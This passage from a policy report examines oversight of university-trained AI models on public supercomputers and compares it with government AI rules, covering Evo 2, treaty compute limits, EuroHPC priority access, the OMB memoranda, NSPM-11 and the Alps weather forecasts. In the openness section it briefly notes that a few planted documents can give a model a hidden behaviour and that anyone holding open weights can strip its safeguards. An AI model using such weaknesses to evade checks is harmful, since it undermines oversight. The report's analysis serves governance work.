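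Open weights also let outsiders measure how useful the model is. *Beyond the Black Box* tested how well a seven-billion-parameter version of Evo 2 could judge which variants of one human gene cause inherited blood-vessel disorders. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, it scored about 0.80 on 309 variants, only 13 of which were classed as harmless. On the 39 variants that several tools could all assess, Evo 2 scored 0.71 and the specialised tool AlphaMissense scored 0.94. Evo 2's performance is respectable for a model with no training on the disease, but it is not a breakthrough.

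Other developers of biological models have made different choices, and *Protein Set Transformer*, the report on a model of viral proteins, lists some of them. The makers of ESM3-open, a protein model, filtered viral sequences out of its training data, while the web version of AlphaFold 3 blocks predictions for certain viral proteins. Protein Set Transformer's developers kept human viruses in their data and judged the risk low, partly because these made up only 0.2% of the viruses in the training set.

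Another team trained viral models on data that included human pathogens. Their paper, *Extending protein language models to a viral genomic scale*, argues that these models pose much less risk than Evo because they analyse sequences and don't generate new ones. Both teams give sensible reasons, but each assessed its own work, and a university's biosafety committee would not normally check a project that involves only data.

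A separate compute threshold for biology also has practical problems. A regulator would have to verify how much of the training data was biological and decide how to treat a model trained on a mixture. Some hazardous models may also need so little compute that no workable threshold would catch them. Evo 2's training data and intended use are better reasons to scrutinize it than its size.

### Treaty proposals that would reach university models

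University training runs have so far stayed below the EU's systemic-risk threshold and the higher American one. Some proposals for an international treaty would set much lower limits.

The strictest of these proposals is *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, which Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) drafted at MIRI. They want the United States and China to lead a coalition to postpone superintelligence, which they define as AI able to plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. In *How to Catch a GPU*, Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) compare the draft's limits with those in three other proposals, by Al Ramiah and colleagues, Miotti and colleagues, and Aguirre.

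| Proposal | Ban above | Licence or monitoring above | University models affected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scher and colleagues | 10^24 FLOP | 10^22 FLOP | Bans runs like Apertus 70B, K2-V2, K2 Horizon 375B and 32B, and Evo 2; monitors the rest |
| Al Ramiah and colleagues | 10^25 FLOP | None given | None yet |
| Miotti and colleagues | 10^27 FLOP | 10^25 FLOP | None yet |
| Aguirre | 10^27 FLOP | 10^25 FLOP | None yet |

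By the short formula, K2 Horizon 7B's training compute is 1% below the threshold for the strictest ban, and counting attention would probably put it above. For models that exist when the treaty takes effect, Scher and colleagues would ban further training that uses more than 10^23 FLOP. If the earlier guess about Apertus 1.5 is right, its extra pretraining used about 16 times that amount.

Monitoring would be demanding too. For a model the size of Lucie 7B, the French team would have to submit all its training code, give officials supervised access to all its data, and use only approved training methods. American and Chinese inspectors at the computing centre would have to approve the run in writing before it started, and the treaty's technical body could halt it later if the model showed worrying abilities. The technical body could also grant exceptions, but the draft's examples are safety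 evaluations, self-driving vehicles and medical technology, not academic research.

The rules would also apply to the computers. Any cluster more powerful than 16 H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to be in a declared and monitored facility, and the draft lists "every supercomputer" as an example. The draft also calls for countries to avoid keeping AI chips alongside other computing hardware, though Scher and colleagues concede that this separation isn't strictly necessary. General-purpose research machines combine the two. The research in a typical academic paper on large models uses four GPUs and would fall outside these rules.

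The proposal by Miotti and colleagues limits both training and computing speed, and the speed limit matters more to universities. It prohibits computing above 10^19 FLOP/s. In 16-bit arithmetic, Alps would be just over the limit, and JUPITER would be at more than twice the limit.

Scher and colleagues give two reasons for such low figures. Nobody knows how much training would produce a dangerous model, and better algorithms could make a limit that is safe today too high later. They say models trained with around 10^22 FLOP appear to have been harmless so far. Both reasons concern what a model can do, so they apply equally to universities and companies. No government has adopted the draft, and Scher and colleagues acknowledge that the political will doesn't exist. Someone who rates the risk of superintelligence much lower than they do has little reason to accept a limit of 10^24 FLOP.

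Low limits are also hard to enforce. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that satellites can reliably find sites with about 10,000 H100s or more, but that smaller sites are much harder to detect. One automated classifier missed all four sites in its sample that drew less than 10 megawatts, the smallest of which was a university cluster. Public research centres announce their machines, so they would bear the full burden of such a treaty, while a secret cluster of the same size might go unnoticed.

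### What heavier duties would cost

Defenders of compute thresholds say that one advantage of thresholds is keeping costs low for academics. Thorough testing is expensive and slow, and small organisations can least afford it. A lower threshold would also give regulators far more work. According to *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, only two models had passed 10^23 FLOP in 2017, but more than 200 had by the time the paper was written.

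Science would lose something if these costs discouraged people from publishing models. *Science Is Falling Behind the Frontier* (Trišović, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) examined how more than half a million papers used foundation models. Since 2019, 78% of the models that scientists adopted have been open-weight. Scientists customised the model in 40% of cases when it was open and 18% when it was closed. They also prefer small models. In 2024 the average new model was 6.9 times larger than the average model in scientific use. These figures reflect the value of open models from any source, including companies, so they don't measure how much science would lose if universities alone published fewer.

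The cost also depends on the duty. Suppose a rule required the Apertus team to put 10,000 questions about hazardous subjects to its largest model, with answers of 10,000 tokens each. At two operations per parameter for each token, this takes

2 × (70 × 10^9) × 10^8 = 1.4 × 10^19 FLOP,

or about 13 GPU hours at 30% utilisation. Generating text often uses chips less efficiently than training does, but even ten times as many hours would be about 0.002% of the main training run.

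The main expense in testing a model is people, because experts have to write the questions and judge the answers. Some of the material is also too sensitive to share widely. Testing what humans can do with a model costs far more. Participants in the trial by Hong and colleagues spent a total of about 22,600 hours in the laboratory, and the result was inconclusive.

Requiring a trial like that for every university model would be absurd, and the full set of duties for frontier companies would be excessive for most of them. That objection is weak against a short standard test, especially for a project that uses millions of GPU hours. A public body could write the questions once and run the test for every team, so universities wouldn't each need their own weapons experts.

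### What outsiders can check and nobody can recall

The institutions' own review, as described earlier, seldom covers how strangers could misuse a finished model. That leaves openness as the main safeguard.

Supporters of openness often compare a fully open model to open-source software, in which many independent readers can find and fix mistakes. In October 2026, Zingg, Tramèr and colleagues tested that comparison against the research literature in *Can Open Be Too Open?*. All four authors work at ETH Zurich, one of the universities behind Apertus, so they are unlikely to be hostile to open models as such.

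They agree that outsiders can check a fully open model more thoroughly than a closed one. Users of a closed model can only send it prompts and study the replies. Users of a fully open model can also examine the weights, read the code, search the training data for leaked test questions, and repeat parts of the training. A dishonest developer would have to hide a flaw from all these checks.

Outsiders can't confirm that the published weights came from the published data. Anyone can check ordinary software by rebuilding it from its source code and comparing the result, but training a large model twice on the same data produces different weights, and hardly anyone could afford to repeat a run like Apertus. Techniques for proving how a model was trained work for models of about one billion parameters but are not yet practical for the largest ones, so users still have to trust the developer.

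The training data is also too large to inspect thoroughly. A few harmful documents among trillions of tokens can plant a hidden behaviour. Even if someone found them, it would be hard to tell whether the developer had added them deliberately or collected them by accident from a website somebody else had tampered with. Using other companies' models to prepare the data adds uncertainty, as when an Alibaba model labelled example answers for Apertus.

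Even when someone finds a fault, they may not be able to fix it. A software project can release a patch, but Zingg and colleagues found no simple and reliable equivalent for language models. Quick ways to make a model forget something or to add safety training tend to fail under attack. Filters on a model's answers work only where the operator chooses to keep them. A robust repair would probably require retraining. Anyone with the weights can cheaply remove the model's safeguards and study the weights, data and code to find better attacks.

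A repaired version wouldn't replace the copies already in circulation. Barnett rates the release of a catastrophically dangerous model as almost impossible to reverse. Such a model might take 10,000 GPUs or more to train but only a few to run. The 16-bit weights of Apertus 70B take up about 140 gigabytes, which fits on two H100s.

Permanence is also one of the main attractions of open models. A hospital or government that has downloaded one can adapt it and keep using it, whatever the developer later decides. Zingg and colleagues consider this independence a benefit of openness.

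Most university language models probably add little danger because stronger open models are already available. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* for October 2026 put the best open-weight model, Z.ai's GLM-5.3, only six to seven months behind the closed models in cyber abilities. An attacker would have little reason to choose a university model such as Apertus instead. This reasoning doesn't apply to a university that publishes the first model of its kind, which is more likely in a specialised field such as biology.

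*The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* suggests that some duties should start at a lower compute threshold for open models, because other people can train them further and the developer can't withdraw them. This is nearly the opposite of what supporters of light oversight conclude from openness. A team could still be just as open in the end if it published its code and documentation first and released the weights after testing the model.

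Tests of a biological model would have to cover more than the version the team plans to release. *The time window before biological AI spreads* recommends that evaluators also account for the abilities a model could gain from additional biological data. For Evo 2, this would have meant fine-tuning a private copy on the viruses left out of its training data before anyone else could.

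## Government workloads with priority, and the rules they run under

A university that publishes a model usually decides for itself how thoroughly to test it. Governments follow different rules when they run large jobs on shared computers, sometimes on the same machine as an academic training run. A priority government workload is a government job that gets reserved capacity or runs ahead of other jobs because of its public mission. Weather forecasting is a common example, and military planning during a war would be an extreme one.

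"Priority" can mean that a job runs first, or suggest that someone checks it more closely because it matters, but a job can have one without the other. Apertus had special queue priorities on Alps, but that didn't require anyone to review its hazards. A federal agency has to follow the government's AI rules for its chatbot even if the chatbot gets no scheduling priority on any computer.

Governments have used supercomputers since the first ones were built. *Computing Commons*, a report for the Ada Lovelace Institute (Davies and Vipra, 2025), traces early American machines such as the CDC 6600 and ILLIAC IV largely to defence funding. The US Energy Department's laboratories later used their supercomputers for a range of work, including climate models and nuclear-weapons simulations.

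### How a government job gets to run first

| Mechanism | What the government gets | Who decides | Status in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reserved partition | Servers that no other user can occupy | The machine's owner and the agency | In use on Alps for weather forecasts |
| EuroHPC strategic access | A share of the hours without a competition | EuroHPC's governing board | In use |
| EuroHPC direct access | Time for emergencies, security or defence | The EU asks, and the executive director must agree | A power in the regulation |
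| UK priority access | Time on AIRR for the AI Security Institute | The UK government | Announced in 2023 |
| US priority-rated order | Delivery ahead of other customers | A federal agency | Routine for military supplies, unclear for cloud computing |
| US emergency agreement | Capacity that a company promises in advance | The Pentagon and the company | Recommended in July 2025 |

EuroHPC normally allocates computing time through peer review. The 2021 regulation on EUR-Lex, which the EU has since amended, allows two exceptions. The governing board can give time to projects it considers strategic for the EU. The executive director must grant direct access when the EU requests it for a health, climate or other emergency, or for a case the EU considers essential to its security and defence. Under the regulation, EuroHPC machines should focus on civilian applications, except when used for direct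 access.

Destination Earth, an EU project to build a detailed digital replica of the planet, shows how strategic access works. The project applied in October 2024. The executive director assessed whether the request was relevant, the European Commission confirmed that the project was strategic, and the director then assessed the technical side. In November the board approved 5% of EuroHPC's own computing time on five machines until the end of 2026. According to EuroHPC JU's *Decision of the Governing Board of the EuroHPC Joint Undertaking No 65/2024* (2024), this was half of the 10% that the rules allow for all strategic projects together. The board can reduce the allocation if the project leaves time unused, and the computing centres must keep the effect on other users small. EuroHPC JU's *Documents* lists a further October 2026 decision on the project's access for 2027 and 2028.

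Five per cent sounds small, but it is a lot of computing on a machine like JUPITER, which has about 24,000 chips. EuroHPC's own share of a top machine can be at most half. Over a year, 5% of that half comes to

24,000 × 8,760 × 0.5 × 0.05 = 5.3 million GPU hours,

almost as much as the main Apertus run. The full 10% for strategic projects would be 10.5 million GPU hours. At 30% utilisation that is about 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP, enough to take a model past the AI Act's systemic-risk threshold without a competitive call.

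One of the strategic projects, OpenEuroLLM, is developing open-source language models for all the EU's official languages. *OpenEuroLLM secures strategic access to multiple supercomputers* describes it as the first AI project with strategic access to several EuroHPC machines at once, including JUPITER. Wood (2025), in *The European High Performance Computing Joint Undertaking*, lists training European language models alongside Destination Earth as a strategic application. An open-source training project can therefore have the same kind of access as a government programme. Strategic status is a judgement about the project's value to Europe, and it doesn't replace the AI Act's duties for the finished model.

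The UK government said in 2023 that its AI Safety Institute, now the AI Security Institute, would have priority access to AIRR. Its AI Opportunities Action Plan of January 2025 also proposed programme directors to steer computing time towards national missions. The public guidance, *AIRR advanced supercomputers for the UK*, lists only public researchers, academia and smaller businesses as the intended users, so ordinary applicants can't tell from it how much time the government keeps for its own aims.

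Under the US Defense Production Act, a federal agency can attach a priority rating to an order. The supplier must generally accept the order, fill it before any unrated order that would delay it, and pass the rating on to its own suppliers. Orders rated DX come before those rated DO, the only other rating. The Act also protects the supplier from damages claims by customers it had to keep waiting. Biden's proposed rule on reporting AI training relied on a different part of the Act.

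It is less clear whether an agency could use a rating to claim time on a company's GPUs. The Act covers services as well as goods, but the agency would have to tie the computing to national defence, and Congress has to renew most of the Act's powers periodically. If the agency succeeded, the university that rented 512 H100s for 30 days in the earlier example might lose them after 20. Its team would have used about 246,000 GPU hours by then, worth roughly €490,000. A recent checkpoint would save nearly all of that work, but the team would have to find another machine for the last ten days and probably couldn't claim compensation for the delay.

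An agreement made in advance would be less disruptive because the company could plan for it. The Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 recommended that the Pentagon make such agreements with cloud companies and other operators to secure priority access to computing in a national emergency. There is also a voluntary precedent from March 2020, when the US government, companies and universities formed a consortium that gave computing time to COVID-19 research.

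### What the United States has put into effect

Most of the steps since the Action Plan have given the military access to models or started planning for new computers. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) reports that in May 2026 the Department of War, formerly the Department of Defense, announced agreements with eight AI companies to use their products on its classified networks. A month later, *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) ordered a plan to give every national-security agency adequate access to advanced computing. The plan, due within 90 days, should include new high-security facilities and a test range for AI, if Congress provides the money.

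NSPM-11 also requires agencies to ensure, through contracts or other means, that no company can switch off or degrade an AI system that a military or intelligence mission depends on. This protects a service the government already uses. It doesn't give the government priority access to a company's other servers, which the Action Plan proposed, and NSPM-11 doesn't mention any agreement to provide that access.

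The Energy Department's Genesis Mission comes closer to shared research computers. President Trump launched it by executive order in November 2025 to build a common AI platform for science and security. The order, as Lockwood quotes it, includes the national laboratories' supercomputers and secure cloud services for training large models. The Department of Energy's *Genesis Mission Infrastructure Team* describes software that works on both open and classified systems. NSPM-11 then directed the Energy Secretary to use Genesis to develop AI for national-security missions.

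Parts of the platform are already running. GovCIO Media & Research's *More agencies join Genesis Mission to further AI-enabled research* reports that the American Science Cloud, which connects models, data and computers across the Energy Department's laboratories, has launched. The Department of Energy's *DOE Genesis Mission Launched* (2026) describes a design with dedicated functions for identity checks, access control and allocations. It is not yet settled whose work should come first. Institute for Progress' *Picking the Right Challenges for Genesis Mission* urges the department to shorten its list of 26 priority areas and to clarify whether the platform is mainly for general science or for those challenges.

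So far, Genesis hasn't ended open competition for time on the department's biggest research machines. The Oak Ridge Leadership Computing Facility's *INCITE 2027 Call for Proposals* (2026) offers researchers from universities, government laboratories and industry up to 60% of the available time on the supercomputers Frontier and Aurora. insideHPC's *ASCR Leadership Computing Challenge Issues 2026 Call for Proposals* (2025) puts the share for a second programme, ALCC, at 10% to 30%. If both programmes used their maximum shares, 10% would remain for everything else.

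ALCC also lets the government favour urgent work without interrupting other users. The Department of Energy's *ASCR Leadership Computing Challenge (ALCC)* lists responding to national emergencies among the programme's purposes. Such projects still have to apply, so the programme suits a long drought or an epidemic better than an attack that needs a response within a day.

On 4 October 2026, Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force, a task force led by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026) lists the Pentagon's chief technology officer and the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission among its members. The group reports to the president and the White House chief of staff. Its announced job is to coordinate federal work on AI and consult companies, religious organisations and others. Its work could influence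 which agencies get computing time, but the announcement gave it no power to grant anyone priority.

### The rules for civilian agencies

Federal agencies that use AI must follow memoranda from the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House budget office. The main one, M-25-21 of April 2025, does not cover national-security systems. It requires agencies to keep an inventory of their AI uses, publish most of it, and identify "high-impact" uses, where the AI's output is a principal basis for decisions that significantly affect people's rights or safety.

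For a high-impact use, the agency must test the system before deployment, write an impact assessment, monitor how the system performs, train the staff who operate it and maintain human oversight. People affected by a decision should be able to seek a human review or appeal where appropriate. Agencies had a year to meet these requirements and must stop using a system that doesn't comply, unless the agency's chief AI officer grants a waiver.

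These rules don't depend on training compute. A model trained with 10^22 FLOP can be high-impact if it decides who gets a disability payment, and one trained with 10^27 FLOP can fall outside the category if it only edits meeting notes. The tests measure whether the system works well enough for the agency's purpose, not whether an outsider could use the same model to plan a cyberattack.

A companion memorandum on purchasing, M-25-22, directs agencies to avoid dependence on a single supplier, favour American products where the law allows, and bar suppliers from training commercial models on non-public government data without explicit consent.

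Separate security rules require a senior official to review an assessment of an information system's security controls and formally accept the remaining risk before an agency can use the system. This step is called an authorisation to operate. Cloud services normally also go through FedRAMP, a federal programme that lets agencies reuse one another's security assessments. A FedRAMP authorisation covers the service's security, so it provides very little evidence of how a model on that service behaves.

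Several bodies can review the work afterwards. Inspectors general, internal watchdogs with a legal right to investigate their own agencies, evaluate information security every year. The Government Accountability Office audits agencies for Congress, and Congress can hold hearings or withhold money. The Institute for Progress notes that Congress has been deciding whether to give Genesis additional funds.

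### National-security systems

For classified work, a user must have a security clearance and a need to know the information, and the computer must be approved for that level of classification. A university's research cluster can't normally meet these conditions because hundreds of people without clearances use the same network and storage.

NSPM-11 sets the policy for AI on these systems. Agencies may use commercial or open-source models, or build their own. They must test what they adopt and be able to monitor and correct it. Commanders and agency heads remain responsible for its use. The memorandum prohibits using AI for unlawful surveillance, censorship or ideological bias. It replaced NSM-25, a Biden-era memorandum, and its accompanying guidance.

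The memorandum left much of the detail for later. A policy on governing AI in national-security systems was due within 90 days, and standard testing methods within 120. The policy should stay as close to M-25-21 as possible where appropriate, so a military personnel office might have checks much like those of a civilian one. The memorandum also called for a classified annex on sensitive issues.

As far as the law permits, agencies must end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against the policy. They can make exceptions for up to a year at a time and must report each one to two of the president's advisers within 30 days. Someone harmed by a violation can't sue on the basis of the memorandum, because it creates no rights that a court could enforce.

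A separate White House order from the same month, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), calls for secret benchmarks of models' cyber abilities. The director of the National Security Agency uses them to decide which models count as "covered frontier models", regardless of who built them. Developers can voluntarily give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners. The order rules out using this process to create a compulsory licence.

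This scheme could catch models that a compute threshold misses, such as a small one that is unusually good at finding software flaws. A university could volunteer too, since the order covers AI developers generally. But a team would gain little from the early warning if it had already published its weights, and if it waited to publish, it might receive a result it couldn't explain in its paper.

### What the general AI laws leave out

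The EU AI Act doesn't apply to AI systems placed on the market, put into service or used exclusively for military, defence or national-security purposes, whether a ministry or a private contractor does the work. The purpose must be exclusive, so if a civilian agency later uses an army's planning tool to manage floods, the Act applies to that use. A product sold for both military and civilian purposes is covered from the start. The exemption doesn't cover police work as such.

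The exclusion applies to the system, so a university would still have duties for a model it has published. If a defence ministry built a secret tool on Apertus, the tool would be outside the Act, but Apertus would still need a copyright policy and a summary of its training data.

The US House of Representatives text of the FRONTIER Act defines catastrophic risk as certain foreseeable risks of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. The definition excludes risks from "lawful activity of the Federal Government". California's SB 53 has the same exclusion.

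The exclusion covers the federal government's lawful operations. It doesn't extend to state governments or to everyone who works with the federal government. If a university trained a frontier model and let the Army use it, any assessment of catastrophic risk could leave out the Army's lawful operations, but not the possibility that a criminal misuses the model. The university would also still have to report a theft of the weights.

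It is unclear whether a federal agency that trained its own model would count as an "entity" under the bill. Private or university contractors run most of the Energy Department's laboratories, so a court might have to decide whether a training run at one of them was the contractor's activity or the federal government's.

### The rules side by side

| | University project on a shared research computer | US civilian agency | US national-security agency |
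|---|---|---|---|
| Entry | Application for hours, usually with peer review | Agency's decision, then a security authorisation | Agency's decision, then approval for the right level of secrecy |
| Identity checks | Institutional account, sometimes sanctions checks | Background checks on staff and contractors | Security clearance and need to know |
| Security | The centre's terms of use | Authorisation to operate, normally FedRAMP for cloud services | Rules for national-security or classified systems |
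| Hazard testing | Seldom required by the centre | Tests of high-impact uses for errors and harm to people | Tests of reliability, security and control |
| Publication | Expected, often including weights | Public inventory of AI uses, with exceptions | Limited, with some rules classified |
| Outside scrutiny | Anyone who downloads the model | Inspectors general, auditors, Congress, journalists | Inspectors general and Congress, often in secret |
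| Remedy | Loss of computer time, but no recall of weights | Stopping the use, with human review or appeals | Correcting the system or ending the contract |

Government rules mostly begin to apply when an agency wants to use a model. A computing centre's review starts before a university model exists and usually ends with a final report. Neither set of rules covers the period between training and release in much detail. An agency can at least repeat its tests when something changes, because it runs the system.

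The table also shows that the government's stricter identity checks aren't stricter hazard tests. Requiring a clearance makes it harder for a spy to reach the weights but doesn't show whether the model gives dangerous advice.

### Weather forecasts and model training on Alps

The Alps supercomputer runs both government workloads and academic model training. MeteoSwiss, Switzerland's national weather service, produces its forecasts there. *Redefining Weather Forecasting Systems*, by Bianco, Kraushaar and colleagues, describes how the supercomputing centre protects the forecasts from the machine's other users.

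MeteoSwiss runs a 33-hour forecast every three hours and a five-day forecast every six. Each is an ensemble, a set of runs of the same forecast with slight variations that show how uncertain the result is. Each run needs eight GPUs. The shorter forecast has 11 runs, which take 88 GPUs and must finish within 55 minutes. The longer one has 21 runs, which take 168 GPUs and must finish within 45 minutes.

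The centre meets these deadlines by running the forecasts on their own servers, where no other jobs are allowed because even a small delay could make a forecast late. Each platform on Alps has its own copy of the scheduling software, so the queue priorities that helped Apertus had no effect on MeteoSwiss. The forecasts also have local file storage, which helps when a training project crowds the storage elsewhere.

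A second, identical cluster is in Lausanne. At any time, one site produces the forecasts and the other does research, and engineers can quickly switch their roles if something fails. The servers in Lugano have backup power.

All this protects a fairly small amount of computing. If every forecast took its full permitted time, the daily total would be

(88 × 55/60 × 8) + (168 × 45/60 × 4) ≈ 1,150 GPU hours,

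or about 420,000 a year. At that rate, MeteoSwiss would need 14 years to use as many GPU hours as the main Apertus run. C2SM, a Swiss climate-modelling centre, puts the MeteoSwiss cluster at about 40 servers, or 160 GPUs. The two forecasts would occupy them at most 30% of the time. Other tasks, such as feeding in new measurements, use some of the rest, but guaranteed capacity always means that some chips will be idle when a researcher would like to have them.

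MeteoSwiss can also get extra capacity during extreme weather. Bianco and colleagues describe this capacity as available on demand, but Coles and colleagues say servers still have to be moved between platforms manually. Neither paper gives the contract terms for how much capacity MeteoSwiss can claim, how quickly, or whose work would stop. The forecasts use an older type of GPU than Apertus did, so extra forecasting during a storm wouldn't necessarily have taken GPUs from the training run.

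Running weather forecasts and research on separate servers doesn't remove every connection between them. Forecasts for Switzerland depend on data from larger-scale models that European partners run, and that data has to arrive over a network. The Apertus team's web crawling nearly got the centre's internet addresses blocked, and a block might have affected forecasting as well as research.

The forecasts also get closer technical checks than the training did. Under the centre's newer system, engineers test a complete configuration before putting it into service, don't alter it afterwards, and can go back to the previous version if it fails. MeteoSwiss joined Alps early and doesn't use all of these tools yet. Apertus users brought their own software containers and changed them as they went along. Checking forecasts more closely makes sense if the aim is to avoid late ones, but it meant that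 looser rules applied to the model, which can't be withdrawn once published, than to forecasts, which can be replaced three hours later if faulty.

### When an agency adopts a university model

If a US benefits agency downloads Apertus 70B to summarise disability claims, nothing changes for the model's Swiss developers, who have no contract with the agency and no duty to support it.

The agency needs an authorisation for the system that will run the model. It normally needs FedRAMP if it pays a cloud company to host the model, but not if it uses two or more H100s of its own. The purchasing memorandum applies to the cloud contract. The agency also needs to follow federal privacy law, since the claims contain medical details, and to add the project to its AI inventory.

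Whether M-25-21's stricter requirements apply depends on what officials do with the summaries. If a summary largely determines who receives a payment, the use is high-impact, and the agency has to test for mistakes, assess the effects and give claimants a way to challenge the result. Using the same model only to translate a public leaflet probably isn't high-impact. A fully open model is easier to test because the agency can search its training data and compare checkpoints.

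If an intelligence agency adopted Apertus instead, NSPM-11 would apply. An open-weight model meets one of its conditions unusually well, because nobody can switch off or alter a copy that the agency keeps on its own machines. The agency would worry more about hidden flaws in the training data, which someone could have planted years earlier.

NSPM-11 also encourages agencies to share AI across national-security missions where possible. A model that one agency chose for translation might later help another select military targets, and the university might never find out. A licence that allows any use gives the university no say in how the model is used. Developers who object to military use have to consider that before release, but restricting use could make them lose the AI Act's open-source relief.

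When a university builds a special version of a model under a government contract, the contract can require security measures and documentation, or limit publication. If the work becomes classified, the team needs cleared staff and an approved facility, and would have to move the work off the shared cluster.

A benefits office in an EU country that used Apertus would fall under the AI Act as the user of an AI system. Once the Act's rules for high-risk uses apply, many public bodies will have to assess how such uses affect fundamental rights. An army using the same weights only for defence would have no duties under the Act, though national law and the laws of war would still apply.

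### Does secrecy weaken oversight?

The case against secrecy is that it limits who can discover a mistake. Thousands of people can test Apertus and publish what they find, whereas only people with clearances can examine a classified system, and most of them work for the organisation that wants to use it. Some of the standards may be secret too. In 2024 the Biden administration published a list of prohibited uses of AI in national security. Outsiders could compare that list with what they learned about the government's conduct. NSPM-11 rescinded the guidance that accompanied NSM-25, so the list appears to have been rescinded too.

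Inspectors general are also vulnerable. The defence secretary can stop an inspector general's investigation to protect national security, but must tell Congress why. In January 2025 Trump dismissed about 17 inspectors general at once. A federal judge later found the dismissals unlawful but didn't reinstate them.

Defenders of the system can argue that stricter internal control makes up for the smaller number of people who can scrutinize it. An agency knows who its users are and what they do, and it can order them to stop. An official has to accept the risk in writing. Members of the congressional intelligence committees can see material that journalists can't. Secrecy can also improve a hazard test, because the testers can use dangerous questions that would be irresponsible to publish. Biden's NSM-25 also had a classified annex, so secrecy isn't unique to the current policy.

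These arguments are strong for theft, sabotage and careless handling, which both the agency and the public want to prevent, but much weaker when the problem is the mission itself. If leaders want an AI system for an unlawful or unwise purpose, tighter control over the staff makes that purpose easier to carry out, and the officials who check the system may answer to the people who ordered it. An inspector general with secure tenure and full access would do more to prevent this than another round of technical tests.

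Openness doesn't close the equivalent gap in university oversight, because outsiders usually examine models only after release. Universities and agencies could each adopt some of the other's practices without giving up much. A university could have a few trusted experts test a hazardous model in private before publishing it. An agency could publish its testing rules, the number of exceptions it has granted and a summary of serious failures, while keeping the systems secret.
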